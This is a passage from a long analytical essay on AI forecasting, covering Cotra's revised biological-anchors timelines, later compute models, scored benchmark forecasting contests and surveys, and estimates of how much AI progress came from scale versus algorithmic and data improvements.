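| 15% chance of transformative AI by | 2036 | 2030 |
| Median | About 2050 | About 2040 |
| Chance by 2036 | 15% | 35% |
| Chance by 2050 | 50% | 60% |

The first reason she listed was a lower standard for transformative AI. In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. She now thought that automating most of the work of AI research would be enough, since the resulting systems could develop the remaining capabilities. For example, if human researchers would need ten more years to build an AI scientist, AI systems that made them ten times faster would cut that to one year.

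This also led her to give more weight to short horizons. She had given weight to long horizons largely because she expected a transformative model to need to learn new skills efficiently. She hadn't seen much evidence that developers could train this ability with little compute, but AI research might not require it. Programmers have published huge amounts of code to learn from, and a coding model gets quick feedback on whether its code runs. She also added an explicit possibility that training would take about as much compute as a brain-sized version of GPT-3, with a horizon of one second, compared with an average of about 32 seconds in her old short-horizon anchor.

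Other changes affected how soon developers could afford the compute. She had underestimated how many operations a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. She also now expected profits from early AI products to fund more research on chips and algorithms, making progress faster than the past trends she had extended. Finally, deep learning had not stalled, and scores on some tests had risen faster than forecasters predicted. Her model had already assumed that scaling would work, so she counted its continued success as only modest evidence.

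The Chinchilla result moved her forecast slightly later. She had assumed that the data a model needs grows as the 0.8 power of its size, but Hoffmann and colleagues found that it should grow in direct proportion. A brain-sized network in her model therefore needed more data, which raised T. A reader found this odd, because developers could still train models the old way, so learning a more efficient way should only bring AI closer.

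The reader's objection is correct if T is the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Cotra instead based the model's size on the brain's, assuming that transformative AI needs a network that large. If the size is fixed, training takes more compute under a rule that calls for more data. But Chinchilla outperformed a model four times its size, which weakened the case for fixing the size.

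Cotra worried about bias in both directions. A large revision would make her 2020 views look unreasonable, which gave her a motive to change them slowly. But most of her friends expected AI soon, and she had heard constant criticism that her dates were too late and very little that they were too early.

### Davidson's feedback loop

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, built a model in 2023 that included the feedback Cotra had left out. In her 2020 calculation, spending, chip prices and algorithms follow separate trends, and AI affects none of them before it becomes transformative. In Davidson's model, developers invest more as AI becomes more useful, and AI takes over a growing share of the tasks in chip design and AI research. This speeds up the growth of effective compute, which lets AI take over more tasks.

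Davidson took the compute needed for full automation mainly from Cotra's anchors. He then added the ratio between that requirement and the compute needed to automate the first fifth of economically valuable work. This ratio determines how long the transition takes. If it were 10,000 and effective compute grew tenfold a year, the transition would take four years, or less if AI sped up research along the way. Davidson's main estimate was about three years from AI that could do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them.

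Alexander says the feedback moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Any error in Cotra's requirement still affects the model, which also adds an assumption about how much AI would speed up research. Nobody could check that assumption in 2023.

### Which number was wrong?

In 2025, John Crox updated Davidson's model with Epoch AI's data. By his figures, effective compute was growing about 12-fold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in the original model. He also added estimates of how much research AI systems could already automate. With both changes, the average date for full automation of the economy moved from around 2040 to 2030. His central scenario gave 2027 or 2028, and his cautious scenario gave 2035.

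In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander applied Crox's comparison to Cotra's model, using somewhat different growth rates. He wrote that Cotra had been fairly close on spending and the price of compute, but had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when they had actually improved by about 200% a year. He blamed her reliance on AlexNet, because researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for a task as old as image recognition, while frontier systems still had a lot of room to improve. If he is right, Cotra adjusted in the wrong direction when she assumed that progress would be slower on a harder, less clearly defined task than on image recognition.

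The simplified calculation makes it possible to separate the two errors. An expected total of 3.6-fold growth with a 1.3-fold gain from algorithms implies that physical compute would grow about 2.8-fold a year. The table shows the wait from GPT-3 to the medium-horizon anchor when one or both rates are corrected:

| Growth in physical compute | Gain from algorithms | Wait | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
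| 2.8-fold, as expected | 1.3-fold, as expected | 20 years | 2040 |
| 3.6-fold | 1.3-fold, as expected | 16 years | 2036 |
| 2.8-fold, as expected | 3-fold | 12 years | 2032 |
| 3.6-fold | 3-fold | 11 years | 2031 |
| 5-fold | 3-fold | 9 years | 2029 |

On Alexander's figures, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the shortfall in growth, measured in orders of magnitude. With Epoch AI's later, fivefold estimate for physical compute, used in the last row, the share is about 60%. If that estimate is right, Alexander was too generous about Cotra's forecast of physical compute.

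But when Cotra moved her median ten years earlier in 2022, her main reasons lowered T. None of her reasons was simply that algorithms were improving faster than she had assumed. If she was right about the main ones, the 2020 requirement was also too high, and correcting both errors would give a date earlier than 2031.

Cotra's horizon is how long the training program must wait for each signal, which is about a second for next-token prediction. Developers have trained current AI systems largely this way, yet the systems can complete tasks that take people hours, according to the research organisation METR. This suggests that training for long tasks may not need long horizons, which would make T lower than the medium anchor. The evidence isn't conclusive, because developers have added reinforcement learning on longer tasks. Alexander concludes that METR's finding rules out the shortest-horizon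 anchor, since the systems have passed a horizon of seconds without becoming transformative. He confuses the task length that METR measures with Cotra's horizon.

Other evidence suggests that T wasn't extremely low. Training Grok 4 in 2025 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the model didn't transform the economy. If algorithms had become three times as efficient each year since 2020, that was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods, ten times the lifetime anchor's median.

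Most of the measurable error was therefore in how fast the requirement fell, and most of the rest was in how fast physical compute grew. The 2020 requirement, T, may also have been too high, but the date depends on it less. A tenfold error in T moves the date by about 1.8 years at 3.6-fold growth a year, and by about one year at 10.7-fold growth. At the slower rate, T would have to be about 100,000 times lower to move the date from 2040 to 2031.

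This conclusion depends on the threefold rate also applying to transformative AI. Researchers have measured that rate on existing systems, so their measurements don't resolve Cotra's doubt about whether gains on measurable tasks carry over to a task nobody has achieved.

Cotra spread her estimate of T over many orders of magnitude, but she could have expressed more doubt about the annual rate, where a modest change mattered more than each factor of ten in T. Marius Hobbhahn, a researcher who later founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued in 2022 that the model was overconfident because it used single values for quantities such as the halving time of compute requirements. His own version gave 2036 as the median year for when the compute would be available. The blogger nostalgebraist had also objected that the algorithmic forecast rested on one paper about image classifiers.

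The same flexibility makes it hard to judge the model by its corrected date. In late 2025, people who had followed the forecast argued online about how much Open Philanthropy had relied on it and whether later models counted as its successors. One recalled that when Cotra's spreadsheet was new, they had replaced each value with one that seemed more accurate and got a median of about 2030. Another replied by asking what the method was worth if it could produce 2030 as easily as 2050.

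The reply is a fair criticism of any single date from the model, and it also applies to Alexander's claim that correcting one or two parameters fixes the forecast. The 2030 date is also a forecast, so matching it doesn't yet show that the model is right. The model's structure can still be tested later. If effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year, it will pass the medium-horizon anchor in about 2031 and the long-horizon anchor in about 2034. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by then, either Cotra's estimate of T was too low or compute was not the main thing missing.

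## 2021 to 2026: forecasts tested against results

Forecasters have also predicted how AI systems would do on particular tests within a few years. Many of those dates have passed, so these forecasts can be scored, while forecasts of transformative AI cannot yet be. The results show whether people expected more from scale after seeing GPT-3, and in some cases whether forecasters underestimated capability per unit of compute or how much compute developers would buy.

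### Finnveden's extrapolation

*Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (Finnveden, 2020) extended the GPT-3 results to larger models. Brown and colleagues had trained all eight of their models on 300 billion tokens, far more text than the smaller ones needed. The small models therefore scored well for their size, and a trend based on size would understate the gain from a larger model. To avoid this, Finnveden plotted scores against loss. He rescaled each score so that 0 meant guessing and 1 meant the best achievable result, and grouped the tests into 11 categories. Most categories improved at similar, fairly steady rates. He extended the trends both as straight lines and as S-curves that flatten near the top, then used Kaplan's scaling laws to estimate how much compute each level of loss would take.

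Near-perfect scores seemed to require at least 1,000 times GPT-3's compute, which would cost about $1 billion at 2020 prices. Finnveden said he would be somewhat surprised if a hundredfold increase were enough. He thought a 100,000-fold to millionfold increase would more likely than not be enough, and that better hardware and algorithms might cut its cost to between $1 billion and $10 billion within five to ten years. He expected such a model to automate tasks such as customer service, but probably not most of the economy.

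GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, provides a rough check. By Epoch AI's estimate, it used about 67 times GPT-3's compute. OpenAI reported these scores out of 100 on three of the tests in Finnveden's data:

| Test | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the right ending for a passage (HellaSwag) | 79.3 | 95.3 | 95.6 |
| Work out what a pronoun refers to (WinoGrande) | 77.7 | 87.5 | 94.0 |
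| Answer questions about a paragraph, often with arithmetic (DROP) | 36.5 | 80.9 | 96.4 |

GPT-4 matched people on one test and closed 60% and 74% of the gap on the others. These results were close to or slightly better than what Finnveden expected from a hundredfold increase in compute. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's design or training data, so some of the gain may have come from better methods. Still, Finnveden stated the forecast in terms of compute, so readers can check it without knowing how much compute anyone would buy.

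Two categories, arithmetic and unscrambling words, did not follow the steady trend. Small models made no progress on them, but scores rose quickly with larger models. Finnveden guessed that these were narrow tasks that become easy once a model finds the trick. Scores on a much harder kind of mathematics soon made a similar jump.

### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt and his group launched a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters based on how accurate their probabilities are. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best scores AI systems would reach on four tests by the end of each June from 2022 to 2025. Each test had $5,000 in prizes spread over the four years.

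| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, problems from mathematics contests | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, exam questions | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2, recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, recognising images altered to mislead the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. Steinhardt (2022) concluded in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* that progress on MATH was much faster than predicted. The best score was 6.9% when the contest began, and the forecasters expected 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt had thought these forecasts surprisingly high. On the last day that counted, Google announced Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text. Bowman points out that the first year's results beat the consensus forecast for 2024.

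The small prizes might explain a lack of effort, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 for a MATH forecast with no such limit. Their forecast for 2026 put 50.3% at around the 75th percentile. A reader of the results suggested looking at how quickly scores had risen on earlier tests after their publication. On LAMBADA, for example, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. That history would have justified a much wider range for MATH, which few models had attempted.

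Any underestimate of how much compute developers would buy can explain only a little of the forecasters' error on MMLU. Gopher beat the forecast with about 1.6 times GPT-3's compute, and Chinchilla did better still with the same compute as Gopher.

The case is stronger for MATH. Minerva's largest version had 540 billion parameters, and PaLM, the model it was built on, used about eight times as much training compute as GPT-3. But as Steinhardt noted in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, that version scored only about seven points higher than one with 62 billion parameters. Google trained both underlying models on about the same amount of text, so the smaller one used roughly as much compute as GPT-3. The smaller Minerva still scored about 43%, more than three times the forecast. Minerva gained much of its accuracy from producing many solutions to each problem and choosing the most common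 answer, which takes extra compute when the model is used but not when it is trained.

The contest also asked how much compute organisations would use. One participant who published his forecasts was less confident than the crowd that the 3.5-month doubling time from OpenAI's *AI and compute* would continue, and the trend did slow. The crowd therefore seems to have overestimated the growth in compute and underestimated the capability it would produce.

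After seeing these results, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. The best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and GPT-4's 86.4% on MMLU was at the 66th. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU, with a median of 72.5%. Some forecasters had evidently adjusted to the faster pace, though two scores from one year are limited evidence.

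### The Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics worked in teams and tried to change one another's minds. At least one participant cited Steinhardt's contest as a warning against underestimating AI. But in the first stage, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score would exceed 55% by 2024, although Minerva reached 50.3% that summer.

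The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
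| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts' figures for the first three are not bad, since outcomes with a one-in-four chance happen often. The superforecasters did worse on all four, but all four depended on the same general progress in language models, so a forecaster who misjudged that progress would probably have missed several at once.

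Both groups overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to be cheaper in 2024 than it was, and much more carbon dioxide to be removed from the air. The two groups were about equally accurate across the 38 questions with known answers, so the superforecasters' poor results on AI don't reflect a general lack of forecasting skill.

The tournament's superforecasters also predicted the cost of the largest training run by the end of 2024, and their median was $35 million, according to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. The post calculates from this forecast and the one for 2050 that they expected spending to double every 8.4 years, which implies a largest run of about $300 million in 2050. Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4 and for chip prices suggest that xAI had spent roughly half a billion dollars training the model by 2025.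 Many participants had estimated the current cost and multiplied it by a modest factor. The experts started with much higher forecasts of spending in 2030 but lowered them after discussion, which so far looks like the wrong direction.

The superforecasters also underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. Their answers implied that the compute needed to match AlexNet at image recognition would halve every 1.6 years, while an Epoch AI estimate from past data put the halving time at nine months. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* reports that the tournament's 90% ranges for growth in spending and for algorithmic progress did not overlap with the 80% ranges in Epoch AI's model. In the formula for effective compute, the participants underestimated both I (spending) and A (the gain from algorithms). The tournament had no question about T, the compute that transformative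 AI requires.

The error in the MMLU forecasts must have come mostly from underestimating what a given budget could produce, because higher spending explains little of it. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training run cost $61 million, less than twice what the superforecasters expected for the largest run by 2024. Under Kaplan's compute law, an increase of that size lowers the loss by about 3%, yet GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU in early 2023.

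The Olympiad result is harder to interpret because, by 2025, developers were spending far more than the tournament's participants had expected and had also changed how they trained models to solve mathematics problems. They did not publish how much compute the gold-medal systems used, so outsiders cannot tell how much the extra spending and the new training methods each contributed. On a similar question, Metaculus users shortened their forecast for an AI gold medal from about ten years to about seven after Minerva, but AI systems reached that level in three.

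### What researchers believed about scale

In spring 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed 480 language-technology researchers, asking about scale more directly than any earlier survey had. 17% agreed that, given the compute and data that might exist this century, scaling up established techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. The respondents had guessed that 47% of their peers would agree.

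The survey statement takes the resources for granted, so it measures belief in scale separately from expectations about spending. It is also so strong that a researcher who expected scale to solve most language problems could still disagree because of a few exceptions. But other answers in the survey suggest that many respondents held something close to the view that breakthroughs were needed. Bowman reports that 51% thought some important problems would require experts to build in strong assumptions, such as rules of grammar or symbolic reasoning. Two years after GPT-3, the scaling view was still a minority position in the field GPT-3 had most affected, although many researchers in that field thought nearly a majority held it.

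AI Impacts surveyed machine-learning researchers on when general AI, meaning machines that could do every task, would arrive. The date by which they gave it an even chance barely moved between the 2016 and summer 2022 surveys, from 2061 to about 2060, then fell to 2047 in the autumn 2023 survey. Between the last two surveys, the date for automating every occupation moved even further, from 2164 to 2116.

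Two years after GPT-3's release, the typical forecast date had barely changed. It moved by 13 years only after OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Respondents may have raised their estimates of what existing methods could do, or noticed how much money companies were now willing to spend. The survey asked for a date without fixing the amount of compute, so its results cannot be used to distinguish these explanations.

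*Language models surprised us*, by Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper (Planned Obsolescence, August 2023), concludes that progress in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts. *Through a Glass Darkly* (Asterisk) reviews the 2016 survey and finds that the experts' predictions for 32 milestones were "just right" overall.

These conclusions are compatible because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an overall result. The 2016 respondents had expected AI to write good school essays in about 2026, but it was doing so by 2022. They had also expected robots to fold laundry and programs to beat the best human players at Angry Birds within six years. Neither had happened when the Asterisk article appeared. Progress came earlier than expected on tasks that a model could learn from huge amounts of text, roughly as someone with the scaling view would have predicted.

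### Barnett's revision

Early in 2022, the forecaster Matthew Barnett offered to bet against people who expected AI soon, but he changed his mind that December. His new median forecast for transformative AI was 2047, and his most likely year was about 2035. His standard for transformative AI was growth of more than 30% in the world economy in one year, or an event of similar importance.

ChatGPT was one of his reasons. He had tried to hold conversations with GPT-3 before, but its replies were often incoherent. After using ChatGPT, he concluded that he had underestimated GPT-3's basic abilities and had been bad at writing prompts, not that the model had gained major new abilities. The amount of compute was irrelevant here because he had misjudged an existing system. The blogger nostalgebraist had warned in 2021 that bad prompts could hide an ability.

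Barnett also thought he should have trusted his own forecasting model, which had predicted human-level language models by 2030. His revision was also partly due to a change unrelated to capability, since he now expected regulation to delay transformative AI by 3 to 10 years instead of 20.

His published figures also allowed for delays, unrelated catastrophes and a 15% chance that his approach was fundamentally wrong. Unlike most of the forecasters in the contests, he gave this last possibility a separate weight, although by then he used it to make his date later. If he assumed no delays, his median was 2037.

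### Closer forecasts in 2025, and another miss

By the end of 2024, a different group was making much better predictions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores a survey in which 421 people forecast the best results of 2025:

| Test | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
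| SWE-bench Verified, fixing faults in real software | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contest tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very difficult mathematics | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasters expected large gains and were close on most tests, though they overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. Their expectations were high partly because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% before some people had answered. They were also an unusual group, since most said they had professional or academic experience of AI and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Those who expected this by 2030 forecast the test scores no more accurately than those who expected it later. People can expect scores to rise quickly and still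 doubt that the tests measure progress towards general AI.

The group also badly underestimated AI companies' revenue. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Because revenue helps pay for compute, even people who predicted test scores well could have underestimated how much compute developers would be able to buy next.

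Cotra came third in that survey, but she was too cautious again the following year. On 14 January 2026, she published predictions for the rest of the year, including one for METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that an AI system can complete half the time. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) describes her software forecasts as already much too conservative. The results were less clear for ten other predictions, which she reviewed five months before the end of the year in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). For example, she had predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal. She had assumed that recent AI proofs refuted this, but when she checked, she found the case ambiguous.

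METR's measure covers what a system can do but not how much compute its developer used to train it, and developers now rarely publish that figure. It is therefore unclear whether Cotra's error on software came from underestimating capability per unit of compute, the amount of compute companies bought, or both.

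## 2022 to 2026: how much of the progress came from scale

Developers made GPT-3's successors larger, but they also trained them in new ways and let them use more compute before answering. The systems of 2026 are therefore a poor test of what a larger GPT-3 could have done, but better evidence on a looser version of the scaling hypothesis, in which developers keep finding new ways to use compute.

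### Methods added to pretraining

Instruction tuning trains a pretrained model to do what a user asks. GPT-3 only continues text, so it might follow a question with more questions. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's method for fixing this. People wrote good answers for the model to imitate, then ranked several of its own answers to the same request. OpenAI trained a second model to predict the rankings, and used reinforcement learning to adjust the original model until its answers scored well. Human raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. For the largest model, the extra training took about 65 petaflop/s-days, under 2% of GPT-3's training compute.

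In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. A transformer does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for each token, so it does more arithmetic when it writes a longer answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues put eight worked solutions in the prompt and raised PaLM's score on school-level maths problems from 18% to 57%. Models well below 100 billion parameters gained little or did worse.

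Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks uses problems whose answers a program can verify, such as sums with a known result or code that must pass tests. The model attempts each problem many times, the program marks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training one of the Chinese company DeepSeek's pretrained models this way. During training, the model's score on a 2024 mathematics contest for American school students rose from 16% to 71%, and its attempts grew longer.

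Researchers had used reinforcement learning for decades, but Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that training models to reason would have been a waste of time at GPT-2's size and became very important at GPT-4's. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce if a model never solves a problem.

Developers can also use more compute on each answer by letting a model reason for longer, or by choosing the most common answer from many attempts, as Google did with Minerva. A forecast that compares training compute with a requirement omits this compute.

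| Method | New idea? | New place to spend compute? |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | Yes, building on earlier work | Hardly |
| Chain-of-thought reasoning | Yes, a simple one | Yes, when the model answers |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | An old idea that had become workable | Yes, after pretraining |
| Longer reasoning and voting | No, chess programs had long gained from extra search | Yes, when the model answers |

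The list fits the weak scaling hypothesis best, since researchers found the pieces one at a time and then scaled up most of them. But these inventions were modest compared with the ones McCarthy thought were missing, and in the GPT-3 paper Brown and colleagues had already proposed adding reinforcement learning and human goals.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI used to train each whole-numbered GPT with about 100 times the compute of the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue the pattern. But OpenAI probably trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) bases this conclusion on estimates and describes the exact numbers as uncertain.

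To compare models that took different tests, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. They assumed that

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the ability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of test b, and α_b sets how quickly scores on that test rise with ability. The function σ turns the result into a score between 0 and 1, which is 0.5 when ability equals difficulty. A program finds the values of C_m, D_b and α_b that best reproduce 1,324 actual scores.

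On this scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Ho and colleagues' estimate implies that a tenfold increase in compute adds about 0.39. GPT-4.5 used about ten times GPT-4's compute and gained 0.49, so more pretraining was still raising ability at roughly the expected rate. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* reaches the same conclusion by extending the trend across eight of Meta's Llama 3 models.

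But nearly two years had passed between the two releases, and Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods add about 0.3 a year even with compute held fixed. With both more compute and better methods, GPT-4.5 should have gained almost 1.0. It lacked the reasoning training used in every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI found it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

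GPT-5 then gained another 0.56 with less training compute. Epoch AI attributes this to new methods of training after pretraining. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for everything that followed. In Epoch AI's illustration, GPT-4.5 received $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training. With reasoning techniques, the same $2 million could bring a model with only $20 million of pretraining to the same level. This tenfold saving in pretraining is rough and varies from test to test.

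The case is evidence against any forecast that equates capability with the size of the final training run. It is weaker evidence against scaling in general, because OpenAI was spending more on research compute. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that this spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, and that most of the 2024 compute went to experiments. Finding a method that saves compute in the final run may have taken a great deal of compute.

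Developers were also expanding the later training, by one estimate tenfold every four months. At that pace, spending of $2 million grows to $2 billion in a year, so the gains could not stay cheap for long. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to take more compute than GPT-4.5.

### Dividing the credit

Ho and colleagues separate the effect of compute from that of better methods with

C_m = k × ln(F_m) + b

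where F_m is training compute, k is the return to compute, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. Models within one Llama family share a recipe and differ mainly in scale, so the slope across a family gives k. It averages 0.168 over three families. Among the best models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed ability fell each year by a factor of

e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

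The ability of the best models rises by about 0.55 a year in total, so better algorithms and data account for a little over half of the rise. That share depends heavily on k. Estimating k from the Llama 2 family alone gives 47%, while using only Llama 3.1 gives 73% and a 20-fold yearly fall in the compute needed. Three families of four models each are limited evidence, and Ho and colleagues give a range of 1- to 50-fold for the yearly fall.

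The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports much higher figures. For each of several levels of ability, the institute's researcher took the models that had reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to their compute over time. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and 60-fold a year on an average that weighted the levels subjectively. The researcher expected a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 200-fold.

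Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match an ability that some model already has. A developer who is catching up can use distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's output. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Distillation is possible only once the larger model exists. *GATE* (2025), which describes a forecast model built on effective compute, concedes that the concept doesn't distinguish between cheaper versions of old abilities and new ones. MIRI's figure suits a forecast of when rivals will match a leading laboratory, but it would probably make A grow too fast in a forecast of when anybody will first reach T.

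Some estimates are lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three between about 3- and 4-fold a year, including a guess by Amodei. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small model from 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU. Epoch AI's newsletter uses comparisons of this kind to derive a rate of 2- to 5-fold a year. After reviewing the evidence, the newsletter's author gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2- to 50-fold.

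If physical compute grows fivefold a year, that best guess implies that larger training runs account for 41% of the growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude. The ends of the range imply 70% and 29%. The share was probably lower for the most capable models of 2023 to 2025, because most of them used less than three times GPT-4's compute, even two and a half years after its release.

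### Gains that grow with scale

These estimates mostly assume that a better method multiplies the efficiency of small and large training runs by the same factor. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They wanted to explain a 2024 estimate by Ho and others that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

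Researchers removed improvements from a small transformer, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains over an LSTM gives a factor of 21.7, but all the improvements together gave a factor of only 7.9, because their effects overlap.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, and the transformers' loss fell faster as compute grew. Suppose the avoidable loss falls as C^−α for an old method and as C^−β for a new one. The new method's advantage then grows in proportion to

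C^(1 − α/β)

where C is the compute the old method uses. With invented exponents of 0.06 and 0.09, a thousandfold increase in compute makes the advantage ten times larger. In the experiments, a transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach one level of loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one.

Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to the training runs of 2023 and found a total gain of 3,360-fold. The move from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and the Chinchilla correction contributed a further factor of 3.7. Together they make up 88% of the total, measured in orders of magnitude.

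On this account, much of what researchers measured as algorithmic progress after 2017 came from using the same invention at larger scale. The latest transformers gain about 63% a year in efficiency relative to an LSTM as developers enlarge them, but they stay about twice as efficient as a standard transformer of the same size. A forecast that multiplies A by physical compute treats the two as separate trends, but A would grow more slowly if compute did.

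The extrapolation assumes that results from LSTMs with at most 20.5 million parameters hold over about five more orders of magnitude of compute. An earlier version of the analysis gave a total of 6,930-fold, which suggests that the estimate is sensitive to changes in the analysis. Gundlach and colleagues also concede that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap.

Their experiments did not vary the training data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that most of the improvement came from better data. Llama 2 learned mostly from web pages with very little filtering, while Qwen3, a later Chinese model, learned from vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Some of Qwen3's advantage is specific to the tests, because its developers chose the material to raise test scores.

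Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, from September 2026, reports an experiment that varied both model recipes and training data. Patel and Han took a public recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on the combinations. Over that period, better data cut the compute needed for a given test score 12-fold, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent. Fully independent gains would multiply to about 44-fold, but the yearly rate measured for both together compounds to only about 15-fold.

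Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, about 30,000 times less than GPT-3. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have more capacity to absorb poor text. They also think work on model design was valuable mainly because it made very large runs possible, by preventing training from breaking down or running out of memory. An efficiency multiplier doesn't measure that contribution, because it compares two methods that both work.

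### Was the transformer the breakthrough?

A defender of the breakthrough view can reply that scale worked only because of two earlier breakthroughs, the transformer and pretraining on general text. Gundlach and colleagues' results give this argument some support. The switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of the gain they reconstruct, and they suggest that future progress may also depend on rare new architectures.

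The reply is a weak defence of the forecasts made before GPT-3. The transformer dates from 2017 and OpenAI had pretrained GPT-1 by mid-2018, so both ideas were public when Zhang and colleagues surveyed experts in 2019. If these were the missing ideas, anyone still waiting for a breakthrough had not recognised that it had already happened. By then, it was more useful to ask what the new methods would do at a larger scale.

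The transformer also differs from the ideas McCarthy had in mind, because it contains no theory of common sense or of how a program should reason about its own state. It mainly lets a network learn more from the same compute. LSTMs kept improving on the measured curves too, so they may only need more compute to match transformers, by a factor that grows with scale. But Kaplan found that LSTMs fell behind on later tokens in the context, so they might never have caught up.

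The reply is stronger as a warning about forecasts. If one architecture supplied most of a decade's gain, algorithmic progress was far less steady than an average rate suggests, and the next few years might bring a similar jump or none.

### Positions in 2025 and 2026

In a survey for the *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, 76% of 475 respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce general AI. The AAAI is an international society of AI researchers, and most of the respondents worked at universities. It is unclear from the wording whether reinforcement learning on checkable tasks counted as a current approach, and reasoning models were only months old when the panel reported in March 2025.

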